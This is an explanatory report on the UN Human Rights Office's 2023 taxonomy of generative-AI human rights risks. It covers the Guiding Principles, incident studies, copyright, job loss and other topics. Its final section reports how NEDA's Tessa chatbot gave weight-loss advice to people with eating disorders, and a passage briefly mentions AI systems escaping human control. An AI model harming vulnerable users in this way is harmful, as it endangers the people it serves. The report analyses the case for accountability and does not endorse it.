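# The UN Human Rights Office's Taxonomy of Human Rights Risks Connected to Generative AI (2023)

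## What the taxonomy is and the UN principles behind it

The *Taxonomy of Human Rights Risks Connected to Generative AI* is a guidance document that sorts the harms of generative AI (systems that produce text, images, sound or code on request) under ten internationally recognised human rights. The B-Tech Project, a programme of the Office of the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights (OHCHR) that works with technology companies, published it in November 2023 as a supplement to a longer paper on the same technology. The taxonomy is not legally binding, and governments neither negotiated nor adopted it. Any authority it has comes from the texts it is based on: the UN's human rights treaties, which bind the states that ratified them, and the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, a 2011 standard for what governments and companies should do about harm that businesses cause to people.

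### How B-Tech made it

OHCHR launched the B-Tech Project in 2019 to work out what the Guiding Principles mean for technology companies. According to UN Today, a magazine for UN staff, the project writes guidance, advises policymakers and investors, and runs a Community of Practice in which some of the biggest technology companies compare how they handle human rights problems. Pacharapan Roehrl's brief for a UN science and technology forum, *Human rights-based principles for AI governance and business* (2024), lists ten papers that B-Tech produced between July 2020 and May 2021, before it turned to generative AI, on subjects such as risky business models, the misuse of products by customers, and complaint procedures. The project also contributed to OHCHR's report to the Human Rights Council on the activities of technology companies, *The practical application of the Guiding Principles on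 Business and Human Rights* (2022).

The UN B-Tech Project announced the publication of the generative AI papers on 27 November 2023 in *B-Tech publishes foundational papers on generative AI*, and said they followed six months of research and consultation. Three outside organisations supported the work, according to the Global Network Initiative (GNI) in *GNI Joins Panel on Applying Human Rights to Gen AI* (2024): GNI itself, an alliance of technology companies, civil society groups, academics and investors; BSR, a consultancy and business network; and Shift, a non-profit that specialises in the Guiding Principles. GNI and BSR both have technology companies among their members, so the industry that the guidance addresses had a way to influence it.

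The OECD, the intergovernmental economic organisation, also gave input, and the taxonomy reflects how it divides up the industry. B-Tech splits the AI value chain (all the actors behind an AI product) into suppliers of AI knowledge and resources, actors in the life cycle of the system, and the system's users or operators. Roehrl traces the same division to a 2023 OECD paper, in which suppliers include data annotators, hardware manufacturers and software firms, and users include banks, governments and individuals.

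The taxonomy catalogues what can go wrong with generative AI, and it has two companion papers. It supplements *Advancing Responsible Development and Deployment of Generative AI*, which this report calls the foundational paper. The foundational paper argues for applying the Guiding Principles to the technology and covers who should act and how. In a passage quoted by Roehrl, it says that the many recent initiatives on AI governance have mostly left out the due diligence that international standards already expect of companies. The other companion is an overview of what companies already do on human rights and responsible AI. The UN B-Tech Project summarised the findings of the whole exercise in three points. The first is that states and companies should make impacts on human rights the focus of their action on generative AI. The second is that the Guiding Principles show how to build layers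 of governance over private actors along the whole value chain. The third is that everyone further down the chain can build on thorough due diligence by the developers of the most advanced models.

B-Tech brought this work to a day-long summit in Geneva on 30 November. The summit ran in conjunction with the UN's annual forum on business and human rights, according to the notice in the Geneva Internet Platform's *UN B-Tech Generative AI Summit*. Volker Türk, the High Commissioner, opened it and, according to the Global Network Initiative's summary, said that the policy initiatives then under way were mostly inconsistent with one another and often gave human rights too little emphasis.

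The copy of the taxonomy now in circulation differs slightly from the text launched that week. It cites articles from December 2023 and January 2024, so B-Tech must have revised it in January 2024 or later. The usual citation, "November 2023", is correct for the launch, but the people who discussed the taxonomy in Geneva may not have seen some of the examples in the current copy. Lazzaro (2024), in *A UN Report on AI and human rights highlights dangers*, was still presenting the taxonomy to readers of *Fortune* as a recent UN report in June 2024.

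### The rights it draws on

The list of rights starts from the Universal Declaration of Human Rights (UDHR), which the UN adopted in 1948 after the atrocities of the Second World War. The UDHR is not a treaty, but two 1966 treaties turned most of its content into binding law: the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights (ICCPR), which covers areas such as privacy, free expression and voting, and the International Covenant on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights (ICESCR), which covers work, health, education and culture. Together, the three documents form the International Bill of Human Rights. More than 150 states had ratified each covenant by 2012, when OHCHR issued its handbook for companies, *The Corporate Responsibility to Respect Human Rights*.

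All of this law applies to states, and human rights treaties "generally do not impose direct legal obligations on business enterprises", according to the same handbook. If a company's product exposes someone's medical history or turns down job applicants because of their ethnicity, the company is accountable under national law, if such a law covers the case and an authority is willing to enforce it. The Guiding Principles are an attempt to define companies' responsibilities to people whether or not such a law exists or is enforced.

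### The Guiding Principles

John Ruggie, a Harvard professor and the UN Secretary-General's special representative on business and human rights, developed the Principles over six years of research and consultation with governments, companies and affected people. The UN Human Rights Council endorsed them on 16 June 2011 in its resolution *Human rights and transnational corporations and other business enterprises* (2011). The 31 Principles, each with a commentary, are grouped into three "pillars".

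The first pillar is the state's duty to protect. Under the United Nations' *Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights* (2011), states "must protect against human rights abuse within their territory and/or jurisdiction", including abuse by companies. This is a standard of conduct, so a state is not automatically at fault when a private company harms someone, but it is at fault if it took no appropriate steps to prevent, investigate, punish and redress the harm. The commentary recommends a "smart mix" of national and international, mandatory and voluntary measures, and B-Tech repeats the phrase in its advice on generative AI.

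The corporate responsibility to respect human rights comes next. Under Principle 11, companies "should avoid infringing on the human rights of others" and should address any harm to those rights in which they have a part. The change from "must" to "should" is deliberate, because states already had duties under the treaties, whereas Ruggie was describing an expectation of companies. The text rules out reading this expectation "as creating new international law obligations". Every company, whatever its size, is still expected to meet this responsibility in addition to complying with local law, whether or not the local government meets its own duties.

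Access to remedy is the last pillar. When abuse happens, states must ensure that "those affected have access to effective remedy", through courts or by other means, and companies should set up their own complaint procedures. A remedy can be an apology, compensation, a fine, an injunction, or the restoration of what the person lost.

Under Principle 12, companies should respect, at a minimum, the rights in the International Bill of Human Rights and the International Labour Organization's principles on union rights, forced labour, child labour and discrimination at work. Companies whose activities affect particular groups may need to consider additional standards, such as the Convention on the Rights of the Child.

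The United Nations handbook states explicitly that the responsibility to respect human rights cannot be limited to a subset of rights for a particular industry, because a company can affect almost any right. By obstructing evidence, for example, a company can harm even the right to a fair trial, which may seem to be a matter for states alone. A company may concentrate on the rights most at risk in its line of work, which the handbook calls "salient", but it must review the rest periodically. Roehrl's proposal of "prioritizing the ten substantive rights" in the taxonomy fits the Guiding Principles only in this sense. A developer that checked its model against only those ten rights would fall short of Principle 12.

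Under the handbook's definition, an action has an adverse impact if it "removes or reduces" a person's ability to enjoy a human right. The commentary on Principle 13 includes omissions in a company's activities, so failing to add a safeguard can also count. An impact is actual if it has happened or is happening, and potential if it has not happened yet. "Human rights risks", the phrase in the taxonomy's title, is the technical name for potential impacts, and it refers to risks to people, not to the company's profits or reputation. B-Tech used the terms a little loosely in its announcement, which also lists the document as a taxonomy of "harms". The difference matters because a company should prevent or reduce a risk but should remedy a harm.

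**Due diligence.** Human rights due diligence is the routine by which a company finds out about its impacts and deals with them. Principle 17 gives it four steps:

1. The company assesses its actual and potential impacts. It draws on human rights expertise and consults the people whom its activity may affect, with the aim of understanding "the specific impacts on specific people".
2. It acts on the findings, which means giving a named part of the organisation the responsibility, the budget and the authority to change things.
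3. It tracks whether the response works, using indicators and the views of those affected.
4. It communicates what it has done, and reports formally if its operations carry a risk of severe impacts.

The cycle then starts again. Under the United Nations commentary, companies should begin as early as possible in a new activity and repeat the assessment before major decisions, such as launching a product or entering a new market. A company may include this work in its ordinary risk management, but only if that system covers risks to people as well as to the business.

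**Severity.** When a company cannot address every impact at once, Principle 24 puts first the most severe impacts and those that delay would make irreversible. Severity depends on scale, scope and irremediability. Scale is how grave the impact is, scope is how many people it affects, and irremediability is the extent to which those people cannot be returned to their earlier situation. Any one of the three can make an impact severe. A single fabricated sexual image of a real person could qualify on gravity alone, however few people were affected. Ordinary risk assessment weighs how bad an event would be against how likely it is, but here severity is "the predominant factor" and probability mostly helps to set the order of work. Under the United Nations handbook, respect for one right or a benefit to one group also does not cancel a failure elsewhere, which is awkward for an industry used to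 defending its products by their overall benefits.

How much a company must do about a harm depends on whether it caused the harm, contributed to it, or is directly linked to it. The handbook illustrates each connection with examples from older industries. A restaurant that routinely discriminates against customers by race causes the harm itself. An internet company contributes to harm when it gives user data to a government that uses it to track down and prosecute dissidents. If a clothing retailer's supplier breaches its contract by passing embroidery on to child workers, the retailer may have neither caused nor contributed to the harm, but the harm is still directly linked to its products through a business relationship.

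A company that causes harm should stop and help to remedy it. One that contributes to harm should end its contribution, take part in the remedy, and use its leverage (its power to change another party's wrongful practices) to reduce any remaining harm. Less is expected of the retailer, which is only linked to the harm. It should use whatever leverage it has and try to gain more if it has too little, for example by joining with other buyers. If that fails, it should consider ending the relationship, after weighing whether leaving would hurt people. It does not have to provide a remedy. Whether a company is contributing or only linked can therefore make a large difference to how much it pays and how much it is blamed, but the examples do not make the distinction very clear. According to the handbook, a retailer that imposes a late change on its supplier without adjusting the deadline or the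 price contributes to the labour abuses that follow.

### Why human rights and not "safe" or "ethical" AI

The taxonomy argues that human rights are a better basis for discussing the risks of generative AI than terms such as "safe" or "ethical", which AI companies and governments were already using before B-Tech took up the subject. The B-Tech project has made the same argument in its public statements.

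Part of the case for a rights-based approach is its precision. The UN B-Tech Project wrote at the launch that such approaches direct attention to specific harms to people's dignity and equality, supply agreed norms for assessing them, and give engineers, regulators and campaigners a shared language. A company can choose its own definition of a safe model, but it has much less freedom to define privacy or non-discrimination, because states settled the texts decades ago and courts and UN committees have been interpreting them ever since. Those interpretations still leave room for dispute.

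The B-Tech project asked companies to consider the full range of human rights because generative AI has so many uses. It made this request in a September 2023 statement, excerpted in the Business and Human Rights Resource Centre's *B-Tech calls for rights-respecting governance and responsible business conduct surrounding artificial intelligence* (2023), and argued there that regulation grounded in human rights would make national policies more consistent with each other. Iverna McGowan, OHCHR's adviser on technology and human rights, adds in *Protecting human rights in an AI-driven world*, an interview with the UN's information centre for Western Europe (UNRIC), that the human rights framework already exists and has authority, so governments facing new questions don't need to start from nothing.

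The September statement also cited companies that use the method. Google had published a human rights assessment of a tool for recognising celebrities, and Microsoft had commissioned an assessment of its cloud and AI services. Both cases show that a large technology company can carry out such an assessment. They are weaker evidence that an assessment changes the product, since the statement does not describe anything either company changed afterwards.

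By July 2026 B-Tech was working on a toolkit and a guide to due diligence for individual products. At a panel that OHCHR and its partners held in Geneva, Pria Chetty, who directs the think tank Research ICT Africa, urged civil society groups to keep speaking of human rights and not to soften the term, according to the think tank's *Human Rights at the drawing board* (2026). She argued that a product can comply fully with the law of the country that designed it and still fail the community that receives it. The OECD's representative thought that the framework for due diligence already existed, but that companies and governments were not implementing and enforcing it consistently.

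## The ten rights and the harms listed under each

Each entry in the taxonomy begins with a short summary of how generative AI can interfere with the right, then quotes articles of international law that protect it and lists examples of risks with their sources. The entries follow the order of the UDHR, so a right's position doesn't reflect how serious or common the harms are. The taxonomy lists 49 examples in all. This table gives the number under each right, the main provisions that protect it, and one typical example.

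| Right | Main legal basis | Examples | A typical one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freedom from physical and psychological harm | UDHR 3 and 5; ICCPR 6, 7 and 9 | 4 | A chatbot gives harmful advice to people with eating disorders |
| Equality before the law and protection against discrimination | UDHR 7; ICCPR 26 | 5 | A model produces stereotypes about a group |
| Privacy | UDHR 12; ICCPR 17 | 7 | Developers scrape personal information from the web |
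| Property | UDHR 17 | 4 | A model trains on copyrighted work without permission |
| Freedom of thought, religion, conscience and opinion | UDHR 18; ICCPR 18 and 19 | 5 | A human-like chatbot sways its user's views |
| Freedom of expression and access to information | UDHR 19; ICCPR 19 | 5 | Convincing false content crowds out accurate information |
| Taking part in public affairs | UDHR 21; ICCPR 25 | 6 | A faked video misleads voters |
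| Work and gaining a living | UDHR 23; ICESCR 6 and 7 | 6 | Automation removes jobs |
| Rights of the child | Convention on the Rights of the Child; ICCPR 24 | 4 | Offenders generate sexual abuse images of children |
| Culture, art and science | UDHR 27; ICESCR 15 | 3 | A model works badly in languages with little training data |

### Errors in the legal quotations

Three of the quotations have the wrong source. B-Tech attributes a sentence on everyone's right to "the best attainable state of physical and mental health" to Article 16 of the *International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights* (ICCPR, 1966), which is about recognition as a person before the law. The sentence comes word for word from Article 16 of the African Charter on Human and Peoples' Rights, so B-Tech probably had the right article number but the wrong treaty. The African Charter binds only African states. For a worldwide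 audience, B-Tech needed Article 12 of the ICESCR.

In the entry on freedom of thought, B-Tech quotes Article 18 of the ICCPR but attributes the words to Article 18 of the UDHR. The two articles are similar, but the UDHR refers to the freedom to change one's religion, which the states that drafted the ICCPR replaced with the freedom "to have or to adopt" one. The misattribution makes the legal basis look weaker than it is, because only the ICCPR is binding.

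The third error is the date in B-Tech's citation of "Resolution 59 of 1949" for the statement that freedom of information is a fundamental human right. The UN General Assembly adopted that resolution, *Calling of an International Conference on Freedom of Information*, on 14 December 1946, according to its official record, two years before the UDHR.

None of this affects the list of harms, and all three rights exist in international law. But B-Tech's case for human rights depends on wording that states have agreed on, so a company lawyer would expect that wording to be accurate. Anyone quoting the law from the taxonomy should check it against the treaties first.

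### Press reports and a count of real incidents

Most of the sources for the examples are press reports from 2023. There was little systematic research to cite on generative AI, whose best-known product, ChatGPT, was a year old. A news story can establish that a harm happened, or at least that someone credibly alleged it, but not how often it happens or how many people it affects. A company needs to know both before it can rank its risks by severity.

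*A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (Li, Bickersteth and colleagues, 2025) provides better evidence, analysing 499 publicly reported incidents in which a generative system was at fault. The researchers, who work at Carnegie Mellon University and had some funding from Meta, took the incidents from the AI Incident Database and the AIAAIC repository, where people submit and review cases by hand. They left out the OECD's incident monitor because software curates it and its definition of an incident is broader. Two of them practised together on a random tenth of the cases, then coded the rest independently and discussed every disagreement to consensus. For each incident, they recorded the type of output, up to two groups of people harmed, up to two harms (from a list of 41) and every contributing failure (from a list of 14).

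Malicious use was by far the most common failure, contributing to 198 incidents, about 40% of the total. Hallucination, in which a model presents falsehoods as fact, contributed to 56. Most incidents harmed people who had not used the system, such as the subject of a deepfake (a realistic fake image, video or voice recording of a real person). Li and colleagues conclude that tests of a model's capabilities mostly protect its users, and that developers must study how people actually use the model to protect everyone else.

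Li and Bickersteth give the counts for each harm in their conference slides, *Existing Risks of Generative AI*. They did not sort the harms by human right, so the match in this table is approximate.

| Right in the taxonomy | Closest harms counted by Li and Bickersteth |
|---|---|
| Physical and psychological harm | Psychological harms 69, of which sexualisation 46; physical harms 9 |
| Equality | Stereotyping 12; unfair distribution of capabilities 10 |
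| Privacy | Privacy and security harms 47; defamation 22 |
| Property | Loss of copyright, other intellectual property or personality rights 69 |
| Thought | Coercion or manipulation 4; over-reliance 1 |
| Expression and information | Spreading misconceptions or false beliefs 68 |
| Public affairs | Political manipulation or interference 95 |
| Work | Job loss 1; labour exploitation 1 |
| Rights of the child | No separate category |
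| Culture | Loss of creativity or critical thinking 19; cultural dispossession 1 |

The right to work barely appears in the incidents, but this does not mean that B-Tech gave it too much space by listing six examples. Both databases define an incident as a single event, and AIAAIC adds that it must be sudden, so neither will record a profession that shrinks over several years. Li and colleagues list this among the study's limitations. They also think that the press over-reports sensational cases such as deepfakes, and that companies under-report problems they find during development. When a report did not make clear whether anyone came to harm, the coders assumed the worst case. In one such incident, a chatbot persuaded a user to have their dog put down, and the coders treated the decision as a mistake. The first version of the paper said that most incidents "are caused by" problems of use,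 which Li and colleagues softened to "are associated with" in the conference version.

Impersonation and identity theft is the most common single harm, with 108 cases, but it has no row in the table because it fits none of the ten rights well. Two men in China used deepfake videos to get past the tax authority's facial recognition system and issue false invoices, which cost the authority 500 million yuan (about $76 million). Criminals have also defrauded several companies by imitating their executives. Human rights belong to people, so the taxonomy has no obvious place for a defrauded company or tax office, though it does have one for the person whose face or voice the criminals copied.

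Many more cases are available now than B-Tech had in 2023. *The Watchtower Imperative* (2026) cites the Stanford AI Index's yearly counts of harmful incidents involving AI of any kind: 149 in 2023, 233 in 2024 and 362 in 2025. More thorough reporting could account for part of the rise. Li and colleagues did not count children separately, but *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026) covers 1,331 incidents involving them, taken from three databases. The numbers were low until the mid-2010s, rose sharply from about 2020 and rose faster still after 2022. Malicious use grew fastest between 2023 and 2025, as deepfake sexual abuse material, grooming and impersonation became more visible. The children's entry has only four examples, although it covers one of the areas where the evidence has grown most since B-Tech wrote it.

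### Three entries up close

The taxonomy lists seven examples under privacy, more than under any other right. Before training a model, developers scrape text and images from the web in bulk, including personal details that people posted for other purposes. When people use the model, they type medical histories or confidential work into prompts, and the company may store them. A model can also memorise fragments of its training data, so someone with the right prompt can extract a stranger's details. The entry also covers surveillance, since a system that can summarise and cross-reference large amounts of text makes it easier to watch people.

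B-Tech's taxonomy lists defamation, where a chatbot invents a crime or a scandal about a real person, under privacy because Article 17 of the ICCPR prohibits unlawful attacks on a person's "honour and reputation" in the same sentence as interference with privacy. Li and Bickersteth instead count defamation as a reputational harm, so a company that compared the two lists by their headings would underestimate how many incidents fall under B-Tech's privacy entry.

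The entry on freedom of thought covers human-like chatbots, which people may come to trust as they would a friend, and the habit of relying on AI to form ideas. The law protects this right unusually strongly. Article 18 of the ICCPR lets governments limit how people practise a religion or belief, but not what they think, and Article 4 bars states from suspending Article 18 even in an emergency. So if a government's use of a chatbot interfered with people's thought, the government could not justify that use by citing a public benefit. It is hard to decide when influence becomes interference, because teachers, newspapers and advertisers shape opinions too, and the covenant prohibits "coercion" without defining it.

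Evidence for this entry is also the hardest to find. The incident study includes four cases of coercion or manipulation, one of over-reliance and one of addiction. Dependence on a chatbot develops slowly and usually in private, and *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* lists dependency and subtle persuasion among the harms that public reports tend to miss. For now, the entry is based more on a plausible account of how chatbots influence people than on documented cases.

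Article 25 of the ICCPR gives every citizen the right to take part in public affairs and to vote in elections that guarantee "the free expression of the will of the electors". B-Tech's six examples of harm to this right include deepfakes and voter suppression. Voter suppression is the more direct harm, because a person who believes a false message about the date or place of an election can lose their vote. A deepfake of a candidate doesn't stop people from voting, but they may base their vote on something that never happened. Political manipulation is the second most common harm in the study, with 95 cases, including generated images of Donald Trump with black voters and a fake address by Vladimir Putin that Russian radio stations broadcast.

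It is less clear how much damage these fakes do. Li and colleagues cite Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, who looked at 78 election deepfakes and argued that fears about AI were overblown because the hard part of misinformation is getting people to see it, not making it. Li and colleagues reply that some fakes have had real effects, such as an image of an explosion at the Pentagon that set off a dip in the US stock market. That is a fair reply about misinformation in general, but a fall in share prices doesn't show that fakes change how people vote. The incident counts don't show this either, because they measure only the number of fakes.

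### Old risks and new ones

B-Tech distinguishes existing risks that generative AI enlarges from risks that are new in kind. Voter suppression is an old risk. People sent out false polling dates by leaflet and telephone long before language models existed, but generative AI lowers the cost of producing thousands of fluent messages in different languages and voices. The extraction of training data is closer to a new risk, because it exposes people through a product that they may never have used and that did not exist when they posted the information. The distinction matters because a company can adapt its existing controls to an enlarged risk but may have to invent controls for a new one.

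Some evidence suggests that generative AI changes the pattern of harm and not just the amount. Li and colleagues compared their results with Velázquez and colleagues' earlier analysis of 639 incidents involving AI of all kinds. In the earlier set, most of the harm fell on the person using the system, and most of it was not malicious. In the generative AI incidents, most of the harm fell on other people, and malicious use was the most common failure, though it contributed to fewer than half of the cases. The comparison is imperfect because Velázquez and colleagues used language models to classify incidents, while Li and colleagues did it by hand. But a separate study of speech generators also found that most of the harm fell on people other than the user.

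### Overlapping categories

The same problem can appear under several rights. The clearest example is the poor performance of models in "low-resource" languages, those with little text available for training, which B-Tech lists under equality, expression and culture. The repetition reflects the ICCPR, which prohibits discrimination by language in Article 26, protects the freedom to seek and receive information in Article 19, and protects the right of minorities to use their own language in Article 27. A student who gets worse answers in her own language than her classmates get in English may have a complaint under Articles 19 and 26, and also under Article 27 if she belongs to a linguistic minority.

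Because of this overlap, the 49 examples are not 49 separate harms, and the number listed under a right is not a good measure of how much that right is at risk. If a company gives each example to a different team, three teams may study the same weakness in the model, or each may assume that another is handling it. Li and Bickersteth put each harm in exactly one category and handled overlap by letting an incident have two harms, which makes counting much easier. But B-Tech's approach is more useful for due diligence, which aims to understand everything that happens to a particular person, such as the student, who lost more than one thing.

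### Rights without a heading

The taxonomy has no separate entries for the rights to education, a fair trial, an effective remedy, social security or a healthy environment, though the first four are in the UDHR. Autonomous AI systems and armed conflict come up only in B-Tech's conclusion, which doesn't follow the entries' format of quoted law and examples.

B-Tech says the taxonomy does not aim to be comprehensive, which adequately explains why some rights are missing. The incident study has one case of lost benefits, the closest it comes to social security, and four of cheating or plagiarism, although the real number must be far higher because students have reason to hide their use of AI. The omission of the right to a healthy environment is harder to justify. That right is in neither the UDHR nor the two covenants, but the UN General Assembly recognised it in resolution 76/300 of July 2022,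 which Shany, a law professor, cites in a paper on AI and human rights. B-Tech therefore had more than a year to take it into account. Only two of the study's 499 incidents involved environmental harm, but the databases would miss most of this harm because pollution and energy use build up gradually.

Leaving out the right to an effective remedy is more of a problem. B-Tech might reasonably treat remedy as the response to a harm and not as another right that AI can damage, since Article 2 of the ICCPR requires states to provide one and the Guiding Principles devote a pillar to it. But the typical victim in the incident study never used the product and has no contract or account with the company behind it. Li and colleagues describe the routes to remedy open to such people as indirect and inefficient. Artists and writers have had to sue developers over training data, and even under the Take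 It Down Act, a US law against sexual images published without consent, victims are responsible for getting the images removed.

The omission of the right to a fair trial is the hardest to defend. Of the 14 incidents that Li and Bickersteth classed as harms to human rights and civil liberties, 13 were an "erosion of due process", and nearly all the due-process cases that involved hallucination came from false AI-generated material in court. In one of them, a Colorado lawyer named Zachariah Crabill filed a motion that cited cases ChatGPT had made up. The court denied the motion, and the researchers counted his client among those harmed, since someone else's use of the tool had set back the client's claim. Article 14 of the ICCPR covers civil suits as well as criminal charges, so B-Tech had a clear legal basis for an entry. The press was already reporting on invented citations in court in 2023,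 so the problem was known early enough to include.

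## Whether the harms are rights violations, and who must act

B-Tech's central claim in the taxonomy is that the most significant harms to people from generative AI are impacts on human rights that states have already agreed on. The claim depends on three premises:

1. The harms are happening, or are likely to happen.
2. Each harm falls under an agreed right.
3. No graver class of harm falls outside the agreed rights.

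The 499 incidents that Li and colleagues analysed are good evidence that many of the harms are real, although few of the incidents involve manipulation or job loss. The other two premises depend on what the treaties protect, so incident counts can't settle them.

A harm can also fall under a right without anyone violating a treaty, since the treaties bind states and not companies. If a chatbot reveals a stranger's medical history, its developer has adversely affected that person's privacy, but nobody has breached the ICCPR unless the state failed to take appropriate steps against such leaks. "Violation" is therefore too strong a word for most of the taxonomy's examples.

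### Copyright

B-Tech lists training on copyrighted work without permission under the right to property. Copyright is not a human right, as the UN Committee on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights explained in *General Comment No. 17* (2006). The Committee, whose experts monitor how states apply the ICESCR, was interpreting Article 15(1)(c), which protects authors' "moral and material interests" in their work. States create copyright to encourage creative work, and its owner can sell it, whereas the right in Article 15 stays with the person who made the work. Groups and communities of creators can sometimes hold that right too, but companies cannot.

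So if a developer trains an image model on an illustrator's portfolio and a film studio's catalogue, both may be able to sue for copyright infringement, but only the illustrator has a human rights complaint. For the same reason, a copyright ruling against a developer doesn't by itself establish an impact on human rights. This applies to the Munich court's finding against OpenAI, which the advocacy group The Good Lobby (2026) mentions.

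The illustrator's moral interests are in being recognised as the creator and in objecting to distortions that would damage her reputation. Her material interests are in earning an adequate living, and the UN Committee on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights says that a state can protect them with a one-time payment or a temporary exclusive right. Article 15 therefore does not give her a veto over every use. But the Committee also said in 2005 that states must prevent unauthorised use of works that modern technology makes easy to copy. It suggested collective licensing, or a law requiring users to inform authors and pay them, and this guidance closely fits AI training.

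A developer could answer that Article 15 also protects everyone's right to benefit from scientific progress. The Committee accepts limits on authors' rights if they are set out in law, proportionate and strictly necessary for the general welfare, and says a limit may require compensation. A legal exception for AI training would probably pass this test if it required payment to authors, but would be harder to defend if it didn't.

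The example therefore belongs in the taxonomy, but B-Tech described it too broadly and chose the weaker law, the right to property in Article 17 of the UDHR. The Committee does link authors' material interests to that right. But neither covenant contains a general right to property, so Article 15 of the ICESCR, which B-Tech already cites under culture, is the only binding one of the two articles.

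### Job loss

Article 6 of the ICESCR protects the opportunity to earn a living through work that a person freely chooses or accepts, and Article 7 covers fair pay and decent conditions. Neither article guarantees anyone a particular job or stops an employer from buying a machine that does the same work. A translator whose clients switch to a language model loses income, but that loss doesn't necessarily violate her rights under the covenant.

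Her loss comes closer to a rights impact if her employer uses automation as cover for discrimination or for getting rid of a union, or if the state does nothing to help displaced workers retrain. If automation spread so widely that many people had no real opportunity to work, it would clearly reduce their ability to enjoy the right to work, but it would be difficult to hold any one company responsible because thousands of employers would each have contributed a little. Most of the duty would fall on states, through employment policy and training. B-Tech's heading fits the fear that AI will cause large-scale job loss, but it is too strong for many individual layoffs.

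### Collective and catastrophic harms

Some of the outcomes people fear most from AI, such as a model helping someone make a pathogen or AI systems escaping human control, don't look like an injury to one person's rights. They can still be treated as threats to the right to life, which Article 6 of the ICCPR protects, because they would kill people. *Assessing Human Rights Risks in AI* (Raman, Chabot and Popken, 2025) likewise matches the concerns of AI safety researchers to the rights to life, health and security. Campaigners have applied the same reasoning to war. In June 2026, the signatories of the Association for Progressive Communications' *Joint statement; AI-accelerated warfare must stop* warned that military AI could facilitate violations of human rights, criminal and humanitarian law.

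The severity test would even put these risks near the top of a developer's list of priorities. A disaster that killed millions would be as grave, widespread and irreversible as an impact can be, and the Guiding Principles give severity more weight than probability.

The right to life is less useful against harms spread thinly across a whole society. If AI-generated material gradually makes public debate less reliable, each citizen loses a little and may never notice. A country could also hand so many decisions to AI systems that its people no longer really govern themselves, even though they are alive and still vote. A lawyer could argue both cases from the right to take part in public affairs, or from the right of peoples to self-determination, which comes first in both covenants. People who aren't born yet are harder to protect this way because the covenants don't mention them, though they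 would lose the most from a permanent catastrophe.

So the premise that no graver harm falls outside the agreed rights is sound for disasters that kill people now living, but doubtful for other harms. Even where the premise is sound, it weakens B-Tech's argument that human rights are preferable to "safe" AI partly because they are more precise. If one right covers both an engineered pandemic and bad medical advice, naming that right gives a developer little idea of what to test.

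### The eating disorders chatbot

One case from B-Tech's sources appears under two headings, psychological harm and work. In 2023 the National Eating Disorders Association (NEDA), a US charity, closed its helpline and promoted a chatbot called Tessa, which then gave users dieting advice.

Nearly 70,000 people had used NEDA's helpline in the previous year, according to WHYY's *National Eating Disorders Association phases out human helpline, pivots to chatbot*. On 27 March, the helpline's staff formally notified NEDA that their vote to unionise had been certified. Four days later, NEDA told them they would lose their jobs. It denied that the two events were connected and said the service could no longer cope, because contacts had more than doubled since the pandemic, many callers were suicidal, and some people waited 6 to 11 days for a reply. NEDA's chief executive, Liz Thompson, later described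 the closure and the chatbot, Tessa, as separate decisions. But in a recording that NPR obtained, the board chair told staff on the day of the announcement to expect a "transition to Tessa" around 1 June.

In late May, Sharon Maxwell, a consultant who had had an eating disorder, tried NEDA's chatbot, Tessa. She recounted in Michigan Public's *An eating disorders chatbot offered dieting advice* (2023) that it told her she could lose one to two pounds a week and should eat 500 to 1,000 fewer calories a day than she burned. *NEDA Suspends AI Chatbot for Giving Harmful Eating Disorder Advice* (2023), which B-Tech cites for the psychological harm, reports that NEDA at first dismissed her account, then deleted its statement when evidence supported her. NEDA took Tessa offline less than a day after Maxwell sent it screenshots.

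Researchers led in part by Ellen Fitzsimmons-Craft, a psychologist at Washington University in St. Louis, built Tessa to choose from a limited set of prewritten replies. Shortly before Tessa failed, Fitzsimmons-Craft was still assuring reporters that it couldn't go "off the rails." But in 2022 Cass, the company that ran Tessa for NEDA free of charge, had added a question-and-answer feature based on generative AI. Cass's chief executive told Michigan Public that NEDA's contract covered the change. Thompson said that nobody had informed NEDA and that it would not have approved the change.

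The answers to Maxwell therefore probably did come from a generative system, and B-Tech was right to include them. It is less clear whether one produced the advice in an earlier complaint. In October 2022 Monika Ostroff, who runs another eating disorders charity, reported that Tessa was telling users to avoid "unhealthy" snacks. Cass attributed this to the prewritten script, but Fitzsimmons-Craft denied that her team wrote that advice. The scripted version had failed before in one of the team's own studies, when a user gave "don't eat" as a healthy eating goal and Tessa congratulated them.

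Tessa's impact on the right to health was severe because of its scale. Eating disorders can be fatal, and WHYY reports that they kill more than 10,000 people a year in the United States. Some of the damage would also be irreversible. The scope, however, suggests a less severe impact. In a statement quoted in the AI Incident Database, Thompson said that 5,289 people had used Tessa and that 0.1% of more than 25,000 messages, or about 25, had been "off messaging". She also blamed a surge of traffic from people trying to trick the chatbot. The figures come from the charity's own defence and don't show how often Tessa failed when someone asked about weight or food. Maxwell was testing the chatbot, and there is no report of a user relapsing because of it, so most of what the press documented was a risk and not yet a harm.

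Cass most likely caused the impact, since its software produced the answers after its own upgrade. NEDA contributed, because it offered Tessa to people with eating disorders and Ostroff's complaint had given it a reason to test the product seven months earlier. This holds even if NEDA knew nothing about the upgrade, since a failure to act can count as an adverse impact. (The Guiding Principles are written for businesses and NEDA is a charity, but it was acting as an employer and a product provider.) Fitzsimmons-Craft's team, which had published evidence of Tessa's faults, was at most linked to the harm. If another company supplied Cass with the underlying model, it was probably also only linked, unless it had sold the model for mental health use without adequate testing.

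The dispute over the upgrade resembles a wider pattern that the UK Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights criticised in September 2026. In *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI*, the committee found that large developers are too free to pass liability to the weaker organisations that deploy their systems, and argued that whoever is best able to prevent a harm should be responsible for it. In this case that ability was divided, because Cass knew what had changed in the software while NEDA knew what its users should never hear.

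The US government also had a duty to act, but its duty under treaty law was more limited than the taxonomy's citations suggest, because the United States has signed but not ratified the ICESCR, which protects the rights to health and work. Cass and NEDA are responsible under the Guiding Principles whether or not the United States has ratified the treaty.

**What would a remedy involve?** Both organisations apologised, and switching Tessa off ended the immediate risk. For a fuller remedy, Cass should have searched its records for similar answers, and NEDA should have contacted the recipients where it could and helped them find treatment. Both should also have explained publicly how the change had escaped notice. For the helpline staff, the remedy depends on NEDA's motive. If NEDA dismissed them because of the union, it owed them compensation or their jobs back, since Principle 12 includes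 union rights. If workload was the true reason, their claim was much weaker. The people who relied on the helpline lost both that service and the chatbot that was supposed to replace it.

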